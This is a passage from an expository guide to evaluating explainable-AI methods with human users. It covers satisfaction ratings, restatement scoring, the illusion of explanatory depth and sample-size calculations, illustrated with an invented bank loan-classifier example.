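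This is evidence that ratings carry some information, although Hase and Bansal had earlier found that ratings of explanations did not predict users' accuracy. Schuff and colleagues think their model may have picked up a nonlinear relationship. But the model describes the same 200 people it was fitted to, and it needs several other measurements for each person. A developer who had only the predictability ratings from this study could not have told who understood the program.

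### Ratings that follow other ratings

Ratings of explanations correlate much more strongly with other ratings than with performance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. A virtual agent suggested answers, and it was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. One group got no explanations, and the other seven each got a different kind written by the researchers, including counterfactuals, decision trees, similar past cases and a probability for each answer. Participants then rated 30 statements about how clear and usable the explanations were, and the total was their score for perceived explainability.

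Perceived explainability had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with the number of correct answers. It therefore shared about 31% of its variation with trust and 2% with the number of correct answers (the squares of the correlations). Some of the link with trust probably arose because people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, so anyone in a generous mood would have given high ratings on both.

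Users also rated counterfactuals higher than probabilities, with averages of 177 and 145 out of a possible 210, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The group that saw no explanations gave an average rating of 158 (0.71 when normalised), even though about two thirds of the statements they rated mentioned explanations. They may have been rating the agent's suggestions or their general impression of the task.

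Many studies include no test. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models, covering topics such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with an explanation of it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 out of 5 without the explanation and 3.96 with it. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

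The effect on ratings looks reliable. It appeared for all seven charts and among the 75 people who passed every attention check, and an earlier study with a different language model gave similar results. But people may have learned to read the charts, or a clear and confident text may only have made them feel that they had. Truss and colleagues mention both possibilities and recommend comprehension checks where the stakes are high.

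A third explanation is that some of the texts were partly advertising for the system. The researchers had told the language model to end with how the chart helps real users and to include relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards ended with the statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. This text had about 200 words, yet across the seven charts people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, and that difference could be due to chance. Either the texts made the charts much quicker to read, or many people skimmed the texts.

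Truss and colleagues also found that nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding. This doesn't show that comprehension led to trust, since both figures are people's own ratings, given on the same page. The researchers could have tested comprehension by asking people a few questions about what each chart showed, with and without the text. If the ratings had risen while the number of right answers stayed the same, the text would have made people more confident without helping them understand the charts.

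### What pushes ratings up

Fluency, the ease with which people take something in, can make them overestimate what they have learned. Schuff and colleagues cite research on university classes in which students learned more from active exercises than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. The researchers thought the students mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. Readers of a language model's smooth paragraph could make the reverse mistake and take ease of reading for understanding. None of the experiments here varied fluency while keeping the content the same, though those using heatmaps and bar charts came close.

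People may also respond to the mere form of an explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a test of this with explanations written by language models. Participants judged how large a model's error was in cases that came with no explanation, an explanation of that case, or an explanation of a different case. Their average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, while accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%. The increase in confidence with the wrong explanation was just short of statistical significance, but neither confidence nor accuracy was detectably lower with the wrong explanation than with the right one.

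Adding an explanation can lower users' ratings instead of raising them. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who got causal explanations gave lower ratings on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale than people who got counterfactuals or no explanation, perhaps because a poor explanation gives people something to object to.

Ratings of an explanation also depend heavily on whether the system's answer is right. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about a passage. Half of the answers were wrong, and each explanation supported the answer given. People rated explanations of right answers better and more helpful, and whether the answer was right affected ratings much more than whether a person or a machine had produced the explanation's heatmap. Nobody told participants which answers were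 right, so they were reacting either to their own view of the answer or to real flaws in the explanations of wrong answers.

Participants in this study who gave higher ratings tended to judge fewer answers correctly. The number of correct judgements correlated at −0.25 with satisfaction, −0.26 with the perceived helpfulness of the explanations and −0.38 with trust. One type of machine-made heatmap got the lowest ratings, but the people who used it judged 81% of the answers correctly, the highest share in any group. People without explanations judged 79% correctly on the same questions, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful heatmaps made people check the answers more carefully.

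The negative correlations partly reflect how often the AI was wrong. People who trust a system will make many mistakes if half its answers are wrong, but few if it is nearly always right. This may be why Silva and colleagues, whose agent was right more often, found a small positive correlation between trust and accuracy. It can't be the whole reason, because trust in their study had no detectable effect on how often people took the agent's advice. A developer should include wrong outputs in the study and report the ratings for right and wrong outputs separately.

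There is less evidence that politeness raises ratings. In their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people give an agent credit for communicating, whatever it tells them. But two of the studies they review in their later paper are evidence against such politeness towards machines. In one, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought that a human had written them. In the other, such explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Participants may be more inclined to please the researchers than the machine. Those in the study by Truss and colleagues saw every chart with and without the text, so they could easily have guessed which version was supposed to be better.

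### Why satisfaction still matters

Some researchers reply that satisfaction is worth measuring even if it is a poor measure of understanding, because users who dislike an explanation may stop reading it and learn nothing from it. Schuff and colleagues make a similar argument from research on university classes. Students who feel that they aren't learning may lose motivation, so a more effective teaching method can fail because students feel they are learning less. Teachers who looked only at exam results would miss this risk. If counterfactuals taught the bank's officers more than feature lists but the officers found them tiresome, the bank would want to know before it introduced counterfactuals.

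Schuff and colleagues describe a usability study in which people preferred the slower of two ways of entering data, as long as it was no more than 20% slower. Employers can reasonably accept a small loss of speed for a tool their staff like. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 expert seminar, calls user satisfaction critical for a finished system but less relevant when the aim is to help experts improve the model.

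These are good reasons to measure satisfaction, but not to use it in place of a test. Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer a decision aid that leads them to worse decisions. The argument also depends on people making more use of explanations they like, and the evidence for this comes mostly from classrooms and data entry. The bank could check this by recording how often officers open the explanations after the first few weeks.

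### What a rating can be taken to show

A rating is good evidence of how an explanation seemed to the person who read it. If most officers disagree that a feature list has enough detail, the developers have found a problem worth looking into, even if the officers would do well on a test. A high rating means that the officers noticed no such problem, but they may also have missed a mistake.

Ratings may be least informative when an explanation is wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlights that were supposed to mark the part of the chart it relied on. In four groups of about 50, the highlights covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right part. People's ratings correlated with the accuracy of their predictions only in the group with fully correct highlights. This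 analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but if the result holds up, developers can't count on ratings to reveal that an explanation method is misleading people.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, and comparing the two. An officer may rely on the classifier too much if she overestimates her understanding, or ignore good advice if she underestimates it. They also suggest analysing each question separately, since an officer might be right about how income affects the output but wrong about missed payments.

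If Method A averaged 4.2 out of 5 on a satisfaction scale and Method B averaged 3.6, with enough officers to rule out chance, the bank could conclude that its officers preferred A. If the items were about understanding, it could also conclude that officers felt they understood the classifier better with A. The bank would need to ask them how the classifier works to find out whether they actually understood it better.

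## Asking users to restate how the system works

In task reflection, the bank would ask its officers to explain in their own words how the classifier works. Their answers can show what they misunderstand. Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that a count of correct predictions can't show this, because it doesn't reveal which mistake in a user's mental model led to the wrong predictions. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A loan officer, for example, might not know that the classifier uses years in the job, might wrongly believe that it uses the applicant's age, or might know that it uses the amount requested but think that larger requests help.

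### When to ask and what to ask

An evaluator can ask for a restatement at the end of a session or after every few decisions. Asking at the end interferes least with the work, but people will have forgotten details by then. Frequent requests capture their reasoning while it is fresh, but also make them study the system more closely than they otherwise would. Hoffman and colleagues suggest in *Measures for explainable AI* that a replay of the task, such as a video, can help people remember. The bank could show an officer three applications she handled that morning, with the classifier's outputs. It should probably leave out the explanations, or she may just read them back.

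An open prompt leaves the content to the user. The bank might write: "A new colleague has never used the classifier. Explain to her how it decides." Cued prompts ask about particular points:

- Which facts about an applicant does the classifier use?
- Which of them usually matters most?
- What would change a "decline" to an "approve"?
- When would you expect the classifier to be wrong?

Open prompts show what comes to mind without help. But if an officer doesn't mention income, she may not know that it counts, or she may think it too obvious to mention. A cued prompt can settle which is true, though it may also reveal the answer. From "How do missed payments affect the output?", she can infer that they do affect it. It is therefore better to collect the answer to the open question before asking the cued one, and to score the cued answers separately.

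The question needs careful wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. This person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. An officer asked the same question about the classifier could reasonably answer that she enters the application and waits for the result.

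The wording of a question may affect how much users say about a system's reasons. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants watched an AI agent play a strategy game and, every three decisions, answered questions about what should happen next, what had happened, why it had happened and what they would change. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) classifies 750 remarks from the answers. When participants were asked what had happened, only 18 of 186 remarks were about why the agent had acted as it did. When they were asked why the agent "did what it did", 55 of 197 were, though by then they had also seen an explanation. A researcher who asks only what happened might wrongly conclude that users have no idea of the agent's reasons.

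### Related methods

*Measures for explainable AI* compares several ways of finding out about a user's mental model. This table covers those in which users express their understanding directly.

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks while doing the task | Rich detail | Slow to transcribe and analyse |
| Task reflection | Describes the system afterwards | Rich detail or a quick impression, depending on the format | People can overestimate their understanding; long answers are slow to analyse |
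| Structured interview | Answers an interviewer's questions | Can probe selected points | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Diagramming | Draws concepts and the links between them | Thorough, and allows any kind of link | Takes time |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Shows how the user relates concepts | Sparse data on events and processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own view | Quick | People can overestimate their understanding |
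| Glitch detector | Looks for mistakes in an explanation | Helps users notice their own oversimplifications | Someone has to plant the mistakes |
| ShadowBox Lite | Lists what is right and wrong with an explanation, then sees an expert's list | Quick | May leave much of the mental model unexpressed |

Teach-back, where users explain the system as if to a learner, is very similar to task reflection. The prompt about the new colleague is an example.

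In the last three methods, users react to an explanation someone else has written, which is easier than writing their own. An officer may spot a mistake about debt that she would never have thought to mention, but she may also accept a wrong explanation because it sounds reasonable.

Schrills and Franke propose that users build rules by choosing parts from a list. Each rule has a condition for when it applies, a second condition to check, and an effect on the output. An officer might choose "debt is above $8,000", "at least one missed payment" and "decline becomes more likely". Users don't need to write well, and a program can score the rules. But the list shows users all the possible parts, so some will guess correctly. Schrills and Franke have not yet tested the method.

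### Turning an answer into a score

Scoring starts with an answer key, which the evaluator should write before reading any answers. The key is a list of single claims, each of which an answer either contains or doesn't.

*Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with an expert's three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control. The expert explains that a control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet mounted on the shaft and calculates the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and the system adjusts the engine speed until the driver turns it off. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts in the explanation (such as car speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as the magnet being mounted on the drive shaft).

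In their example, a user responding to this explanation agrees that the system has to know the car's speed and control the throttle or accelerator. A lenient coder could match these comments to two of the six propositions, while a strict one might reject the second comment because it doesn't mention the motor. The user also objects that cruise control doesn't detect the engine speed, but the expert never claimed it did. The key should therefore state which paraphrases count, with examples.

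Two scores are useful:

completeness = propositions in the key that the answer contains ÷ all propositions in the key

accuracy = correct propositions in the answer ÷ all propositions in the answer

Hoffman and colleagues describe completeness as the percentage of the user's propositions that also appear in the expert's explanation. Taken literally, this is closer to accuracy, because a user who made one correct statement and stopped would score 100%.

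In this invented example, a loan officer has read Method A's feature list for the applicant who earns $42,000. The key has six propositions:

1. Missed payments counted towards declining.
2. Missed payments weighed most.
3. Debt counted towards declining.
4. Income counted towards approving.
5. The amount requested counted towards declining.
6. Years in the job counted towards approving.

The officer writes: "It was mostly the two missed payments. The debt counted against the applicant too, and the income helped a bit. I think age came into it as well." This answer has five propositions, because the first sentence claims both that missed payments counted against the applicant and that they weighed most. Four match the key, so completeness is 4 ÷ 6 = 67% and accuracy is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. The officer left out the amount requested and the years in the job, and wrongly added age.

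Two people should code the answers independently, without knowing which explanation method each user saw. This blinding is imperfect, since an officer who writes that $6,500 of debt would have been fine has obviously read the counterfactual. The evaluator then checks how well the coders agree. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

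Suppose 20 officers answer, so each coder makes 120 judgements about whether a proposition is present. Both coders mark 54 as present and 42 as absent, and they disagree on the other 24. Observed agreement is 96 ÷ 120 = 0.80. The first coder marks half as present and the second marks 60%, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Many researchers would consider this acceptable but would want to clarify the key and try again.

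Raw agreement can be misleading when most propositions are absent. If each coder marks 12 of the 120 as present and they never mark the same one, they agree 80% of the time, because both mark the other 96 as absent. Kappa is −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

A language model could do some of the coding, which would help a bank with hundreds of answers. The developers should check it as they would any new coder, by comparing its marks with those of two people on the same sample, proposition by proposition. The sample has to be big enough to give a precise estimate. With only 25 checks, as in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review, a match of 88% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The sample should also include fluent answers that only sound as if they contain the proposition, because a model might give them credit.

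### Two answer keys

The key in the loan example came from the explanation's text, so the officer's score measures how well she took in what she read. To find out whether she understands the classifier, the developers need a second key based on what the classifier actually does.

Suppose the feature list was unfaithful in this case. The developers rerun the application with different inputs and find that debt weighed most, missed payments made no difference, and the other three facts counted in the directions the list gave. The officer's answer now scores much lower.

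| Officer's proposition | Key from the explanation's text | Key from the classifier's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments counted towards declining | Correct | Wrong |
| Missed payments weighed most | Correct | Wrong |
| Debt counted towards declining | Correct | Correct |
| Income counted towards approving | Correct | Correct |
| Age counted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Completeness | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
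| Accuracy | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An officer who repeated the list perfectly would score six out of six on the first key but only four on the second. Her mistake about missed payments would come from the explanation, which she had read carefully.

*We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) describes a real method for explaining a classifier's predictions of whether offenders would reoffend. For each prediction, the method reported how many similar people in the training data had reoffended. In one case, the classifier predicted that a person was likely to reoffend, and the explanation was that two of eight similar people had. The classifier did not make its predictions by looking up similar people. A user who wrote that it did would have misunderstood the classifier, even though they had understood the explanation.

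The choice of key also affects comparisons between explanation methods. Method B's counterfactual contains little more than one proposition, that $6,500 of debt would have led to approval, so an officer can restate it completely in one sentence, while Method A's list takes six sentences. A higher score for B on the text keys would mean only that B gives people less to remember. On the behaviour key, both groups are scored against the same propositions.

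A behaviour key can be hard to write. Schrills and Franke note that developers may be unable to extract a system's workings or present them understandably. They suggest using a mock system with rules the researchers have chosen, which makes the key certain but means the study no longer tests the real system. For the bank's classifier, which has only five inputs, the developers could establish much of its behaviour by changing the inputs one or two at a time. They should leave anything they can't establish out of the key.

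### Studies of people watching game-playing agents

A group at Oregon State University did the most detailed work on restatement, studying people who watched AI agents play strategy games. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to high scores.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 students who had never taken an AI course. In the game they saw, an agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which show how many points of each type the agent expected from each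 action. The fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions by an agent before seeing the action and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described the steps in the agent's method. Two researchers coded a fifth of the answers with 18 codes and reached more than 80% agreement on the Jaccard index, and one of them then coded the rest. This index is the number of codes both coders applied divided by the number at least one applied. Unlike raw agreement, it ignores codes that neither applied, but it doesn't correct for chance as kappa does. Each of the agent's four basic concepts counted for 25% of the score, with small bonuses for subtle points and small deductions for errors. Changing the size of the bonuses and deductions made little difference to the comparison between groups.

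The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.01). The same comparison for saliency maps was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

Some of the advantage of reward bars may come from people repeating what the tutorial told them. One of the four basic concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen reward bars. But the tutorial had described these bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people could have earned a quarter of the marks by repeating that description.

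A subtler finding is harder to dismiss this way. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies. It had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its estimates still included the penalties for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight people noticed this excessive caution, and all eight had seen reward bars. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps, but so had about half of all participants, so that could easily be chance.

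The group then built an agent that plans by predicting future states of a more complex game. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which 11 people saw a tree of these predictions and another 11 saw a version cut down to the immediate options. The researchers counted statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation. Ten of the people with the full tree made such statements, 48 in total, while five of the others made 20. People used the fuller explanation more, but the counts don't measure whether their conclusions were right.

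Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, checked whether people were right. They gave 65 experienced players the same explanations of the planning agent and asked them to find problems in its reasoning. The two decisions they chose contained ten faults, such as a prediction that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. All participants predicted what the agent would do and then described what it had done. The 33 in the guided group also answered why it had done this and what they would change. They had to finish describing the problems in one row of the explanation before moving to the next, and could label each problem.

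| Measure | Guided group (33) | Unguided group (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real faults) | 18% | 12% |

Participants could earn one point for locating each fault and one for describing it, with half a point for a partly correct description. Going by average recall, guided participants found about three times as many faults as the others. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Precision was low partly because the instructions told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, so a player could reasonably object to a poor strategy that wasn't among the ten faults.

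The difference in recall is large (1.12 standard deviations), but reflection alone may not have caused it. The guided group also had to work through the explanation row by row, which could have helped even without the extra questions. Both groups got the same explanations, though, so results for one explanation method can still differ greatly depending on what else participants have to do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

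People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

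Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. This suggests that people weren't simply becoming more modest each time someone asked them to rate their knowledge, which should have lowered their ratings by similar amounts for any kind of knowledge.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested for the illusion with explanations of an AI system much like the bank's. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The explanations coloured each fact in a request red or blue to show whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could also load other requests and try invented ones. Forty people recruited through a university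 took part in moderated video calls, and 107 crowd workers took part online without a moderator.

After exploring the explanations, participants wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model made its predictions. They then took an eight-question prediction test and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others.

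| Stage | Average rating, moderated | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After writing an explanation, 48% of people in the moderated group lowered their ratings of their own understanding, and the overall drop was clear. In the online group 25% did, and the drop was not statistically significant. Moderated participants spent longer writing (10.9 minutes on average, against 6.7), and Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining corrects overconfidence only if people are willing to make the effort. This is plausible, but the groups also came from different populations, and the moderator's presence may have made people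 more modest.

The online group's ratings fell only after participants saw their test results. The average rating then dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanations. They had averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group averaged 2.85. Nobody took the test without seeing the explanations, so these results don't show that the explanations made anyone's understanding worse.

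Chromik and colleagues did not include a comparison like Rozenblit and Keil's film plots, or a group that rated its understanding twice without writing in between, so some of the fall in the moderated group could come from repeated rating. They also used the writing task to prompt reflection, and measured actual understanding with the prediction test instead of scoring what people had written. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust ratings of understanding that users give right after reading an explanation, as on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

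Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the overconfidence arises. All six realised that the facts in a request affected each other, but they often misjudged how much. They tended to remember a surprising result as a simple rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also played a part. A bank that scored such an answer would find a specific mistake to correct.

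### When restatement misleads

Restatement scores depend partly on how well people write. An officer who writes three careful paragraphs will usually mention more of the points in the scoring key than a colleague who understands just as much but writes one line. Cued questions, interviews and diagrams reduce this problem. When a study compares explanation methods, random assignment should spread good writers fairly evenly across large groups, but a few good writers can easily distort the results of a small group.

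Some people can use knowledge that they can't put into words. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study of a simulated industrial process in which people could control the process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. An experienced loan officer might likewise have a good sense of which applications the classifier will decline but explain the reasons poorly.

People can also describe a system well but predict its behaviour poorly. The same review cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In the tank game, participants with both kinds of explanation gave better descriptions than those with none. But on three of the 14 decisions, they were the worst of the four groups at predicting the agent's move, and those without explanations were the best. Anderson and colleagues think the participants with both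 kinds had too much information to apply in the time available. Dodge and Burnett add that the decisions varied greatly in difficulty, which can hide differences between groups.

Parroting is easiest to detect with a case that the explanation didn't cover. If an officer has written that missed payments weigh most, the evaluator can ask what she would expect for someone with no missed payments and a very large debt, and why. An officer who has only memorised the list will have little to say. Hiding the explanation while people answer also helps, although a short feature list is easy to memorise.

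Asking people to explain something also teaches them. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a large body of research in which learners understood material better after explaining it to themselves, whether or not a teacher had prompted them. Many of Chromik and colleagues' participants noticed a similar benefit. In the moderated group, 85% agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, and 69% of the online group agreed.

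Restating how a system works can improve users' understanding of it, which helps in training but can distort an evaluation. If the bank's officers explain the classifier after every third application, they may understand it much better than officers who see the same explanations in ordinary work. Even a study without a restatement task can have this effect. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) warns that experiments tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. The bank could estimate the effect of restating by asking a random half of the officers to do it and then giving everyone the same test.

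Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for a close look at mental models. If the quality of participants' mental models correlates with their performance, later studies could measure performance alone, which would save a lot of work coding answers. But 12 people are too few to establish this, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. A dozen answers are more useful for finding out what people misunderstand. If five of 12 officers write that the classifier uses the applicant's age, the developers have found a misconception that their explanations need to correct.

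## Comparing explanation methods across groups of users

To choose between its feature lists and counterfactuals, the bank can give each to a different group of officers and see which group does better. Whether the developers compare ratings, restatements or decisions, they have to separate the effect of the explanations from differences between the officers, differences between the applications, and luck.

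### Assigning people to methods

Random assignment ensures that differences between officers favour neither method on average, and a statistical test allows for the imbalance that remains by chance. If the bank instead gave A to its city branches and B to its rural ones, a gap in the results might come from the officers' experience or from the applicants they usually see. Officers who share an office may look at each other's explanations, so the bank might have to assign whole branches at random. It would then need many branches, because colleagues tend to resemble each other.

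The protection weakens if many people drop out. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, compared two ways of generating counterfactuals in a game about feeding an alien, with a control group that got no explanations. Of 101 participants, they kept 70 who had completed the experiment, 24 of them in the control group. The researchers' own method performed better than the other. But if confused players were more likely to give up with one method than with the other, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

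Each officer can also use both methods, which removes most of the differences between people from the comparison. Researchers call this a within-subjects design, and the version with separate groups a between-subjects design. To counterbalance the order, half the officers should start with A and half with B, so that practice and fatigue affect both methods equally. The bank should also swap the two sets of applications between the methods, in case one set is harder.

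Even with counterbalancing, people carry what they learned from the first method into the second. An officer who has read 50 feature lists knows that missed payments weigh heavily, and she will still know it when she sees the counterfactuals. If A teaches things that help with B but not the other way round, B will look better than it is. The developers can check for this by comparing only the first half of each session, when nobody has seen the other method. Separate groups are usually safer for testing understanding, but people who have seen both methods can better judge which they prefer.

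### Groups without a real explanation

If A beats B, A may be helpful or B may be harmful. To find out which, the bank needs a control group that sees the classifier's outputs without explanations. It also needs a group that gets an empty, or placebic, explanation of about the same length and layout as the real ones. Without this group, the bank can't rule out that the officers decide better merely because the extra text slows them down.

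Many evaluations lack these comparisons. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues surveyed 42 studies in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Sixteen assessed a method without comparing it to anything. Another 14 compared doctors working alone with doctors who had an AI system and its explanations, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the AI's advice. Only two compared the AI with and without explanations. Researchers ran no statistical test in 29 of the 42 studies, and nobody had registered a plan in advance. Half of the papers reported a positive effect.

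### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the true difference between two methods is d standard deviations and each group has n people. By chance, the observed difference will vary from study to study with a standard error of √(2/n), also in standard deviations. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that mark, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

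d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and, solving for n,

n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 393. Haag's pooled estimate of the effect of adding an explanation to AI advice was 0.09, which would take about 1,940 people per group to detect.

A study that is too small will usually miss a real effect and will exaggerate any it does find. With 20 people per group, only observed differences above about 0.62 standard deviations are significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least threefold.

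Within-subjects designs, in which each person uses both methods, need far fewer people than designs with separate groups. If a person's scores with the two methods correlate at r, the total number of people needed is about 15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d², where d is the effect size. With d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, a within-subjects study needs 32 people, while a study with two separate groups needs 126. The smaller sample is attractive when the users are busy professionals, but the design depends on one method not affecting how people use the other.

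### Reading a result

In this invented result, the bank has 252 officers in four groups of 63. Each officer decides on 20 past loans, for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid. The standard deviation of the scores is 2.5 in every group.

| Group | Average number right out of 20 | Difference from no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.0 | |
| Empty explanation | 13.9 | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.8) |
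| Method A | 14.2 | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) |
| Method B | 12.9 | −1.1 (−2.0 to −0.2) |

The difference between A and B is 1.3 loans, with a standard error of 2.5 × √(2/63) = 0.45 and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.2. If the bank had tested only A and B, it would have concluded that A was better and probably introduced it. The control group shows that officers did about as well with no explanation as with A, and that most of the gap comes from B making decisions worse. The developers can't conclude that A is useless, because the interval for A against no explanation includes a gain of about one loan in 20, which might be worth having.

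Four groups make six pairs. If no method had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. It's somewhat lower here because the pairs share groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.008. The difference between A and B is still significant at this threshold (p = 0.004), but the difference between B and no explanation isn't (p = 0.015). Comparing every pair on accuracy, speed, satisfaction and trust would take 24 tests, so it's better to choose one main comparison and one main measure before collecting any data.

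Repeated answers from one person can make a study look bigger than it is. The 63 officers with Method A made 1,260 decisions, but a careless officer's 20 decisions will tend to be worse than average together. The calculation above avoids the problem by giving each officer a single score. In percentage points, it puts the gap between A and B at 6.5, plus or minus 4.4. If the developers treated all the decisions as independent, they would get a margin of only 3.6. In general, m answers per person are worth

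m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Six answers that correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.7. A multilevel model, which estimates the variation between people separately, can also handle this.

### A proxy task and a real decision

A proxy task is an artificial task that stands in for the one users will really do. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested the same two kinds of explanation on a proxy task and on a real decision, and a different kind did better on each.

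Participants saw 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly, as when it mistook beets for bacon. Everyone who got explanations saw one kind for 12 photos and the other for the remaining 12, in counterbalanced order.

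In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 other people made their own judgement about the fat content. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 got only its recommendation and 65 got its recommendation with explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
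| Proxy task: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

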